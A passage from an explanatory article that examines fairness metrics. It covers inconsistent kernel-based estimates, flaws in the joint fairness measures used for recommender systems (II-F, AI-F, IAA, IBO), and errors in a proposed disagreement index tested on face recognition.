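| Logistic regression and a Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Gaussian and polynomial kernels | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

A kernel lets the classifier fit curved relationships. On the insurance data, the two kernel versions tended to rank the models in opposite orders, although both estimate the same quantity from the same predictions. By Friedler and colleagues' rule, they would look like different metrics. In 40 artificial datasets, the estimates became less consistent as the gap between the groups widened, probably because the classifier becomes almost certain of each person's group. A probability of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, and 0.9999 gives 9,999, so a tiny change in confidence multiplies the ratio by about ten.

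### Recommender systems and flaws in definitions

Many fairness metrics for recommender systems concern the items being recommended, such as songs or a seller's products. Some measure only whether items get equal exposure. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, 2024) studied joint measures, which also consider whether users would find the items relevant. They collected all nine joint measures (counting variants separately) published for recommender systems up to October 2023, and computed them for four recommenders on data about music, beauty products, short videos and films. Most measures correlated only weakly with one another, and some contradicted each other.

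Two of the measures, II-F and AI-F, show that a small difference in a formula can matter. Both compare an item's exposure with an ideal in which equally relevant items get equal exposure. II-F squares the difference for each user separately, while AI-F averages exposure over all users before squaring the difference.

Suppose two users would like songs X and Y equally. First place in a list gives an exposure of 1 and second place 0.8, so the ideal exposure is 0.9 for each song.

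| Lists | II-F (0 is best) | AI-F (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Each song comes first for one user | 0.01 | 0 |
| X comes first for both users | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only AI-F registers that the second system always puts Y below X. A musician would have good reason to prefer it.

The same study found that most joint measures give scores clustered at the low end of their range. II-F scores are almost bound to be low because the formula averages over every item in the catalogue, and most items are neither relevant to a given user nor recommended to them. If a user would like eight of the 2,823 items in the music dataset and the system recommends ten others, II-F for that user is only about 0.002, on a scale from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (the worst). A correlation doesn't show this problem, because it stays the same when all the scores shrink by the same factor.

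Other flaws are easier to find in the formulas than in the results. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis, catalogues them by measure:

- **IAA** compares each item's exposure with its relevance, but it gives the last place in a list an exposure of zero. An item in tenth place in a top ten therefore counts the same as one that the user never sees.
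- **IFD÷**, which compares exposure per unit of relevance between pairs of items, is insensitive to where the visible list ends. Its formula counts exposure in places that no user reaches.
- **IBO and IWO** give the share of items that do at least 10% better or worse than they would in a random order. The original formulas divide by zero for any item that no user finds relevant.

Some measures also can't reach their theoretical best or worst score, so a reader may think a system is only moderately fair when it is as fair as the measure allows. Two measures with the same flaw could correlate perfectly. Checking formulas on small examples takes less work than running four recommenders on four datasets, and it should come first.

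### A disagreement index for face recognition

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes the Fairness Disagreement Index, which measures how much fairness metrics conflict. Alsayed tries it on a face-recognition model that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs come from a public collection without demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. These groups are enough to try out the formula, but the results can't show that metrics conflict about race or sex.

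The index first rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of metrics, it then takes the average difference between the groups' values and the average difference between the groups' ranks, giving the two averages equal weight. Finally, it averages the results over all pairs. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement, and reports values from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model at the thresholds listed and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another.

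The paper's own example shows no such disagreement:

| First letter of name | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics put the groups in the same order from best to worst. But the formula doesn't account for higher numbers being better for accuracy and worse for error rates. If the highest number ranks first on every metric, the best-performing group comes first for accuracy and last for both error rates.

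| How the index is calculated | Difference in values | Difference in ranks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest number ranks first | 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| Best result ranks first | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Random rankings, evenly spaced values | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Unless the metrics are aligned to run in the same direction, three that agree completely about the order of the groups get a higher conflict score than three random rankings. Alsayed's values of 1.10 to 1.14 are higher still, close to the maximum of about 1.17 for three metrics and four groups. More conflict than random numbers would produce is a strong sign that some of the metrics run in opposite directions.

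Misalignment probably explains only part of the result. If the two error rates had ranked the groups identically, reversing accuracy could not have raised the index above 1.00. The error rates probably ranked the groups differently at those thresholds, but the index mixes that real conflict with the false one created by misalignment.

The accuracies in the example table are also inconsistent with its error rates. Accuracy is 1 minus a weighted average of the two error rates, so the first group's accuracy must be between 0.95 and 0.97, but the table gives 0.90. The other three rows are impossible for the same reason.

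Even with the directions aligned, the index would add little. Its rank component is Spearman's footrule, an old measure of the distance between rankings, divided by the number of groups. This component's scale changes with the number of groups, so two opposite rankings differ by 2 with four groups and by 5 with ten. An ordinary rank correlation gives much the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. The index also compares how metrics rank groups within one model, so a buyer can't use it to check whether the metrics rank models the same way.

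The unaligned index would probably pass Friedler and colleagues' test because it behaves very differently from a rank correlation, but that difference comes only from the error. Alsayed's data do contain one clear conflict between metrics, visible without an index. As the threshold rises, the gap in false negative rates grows, while the gap in false positive rates falls towards zero because the model accepts almost no pairs of photographs from any group.
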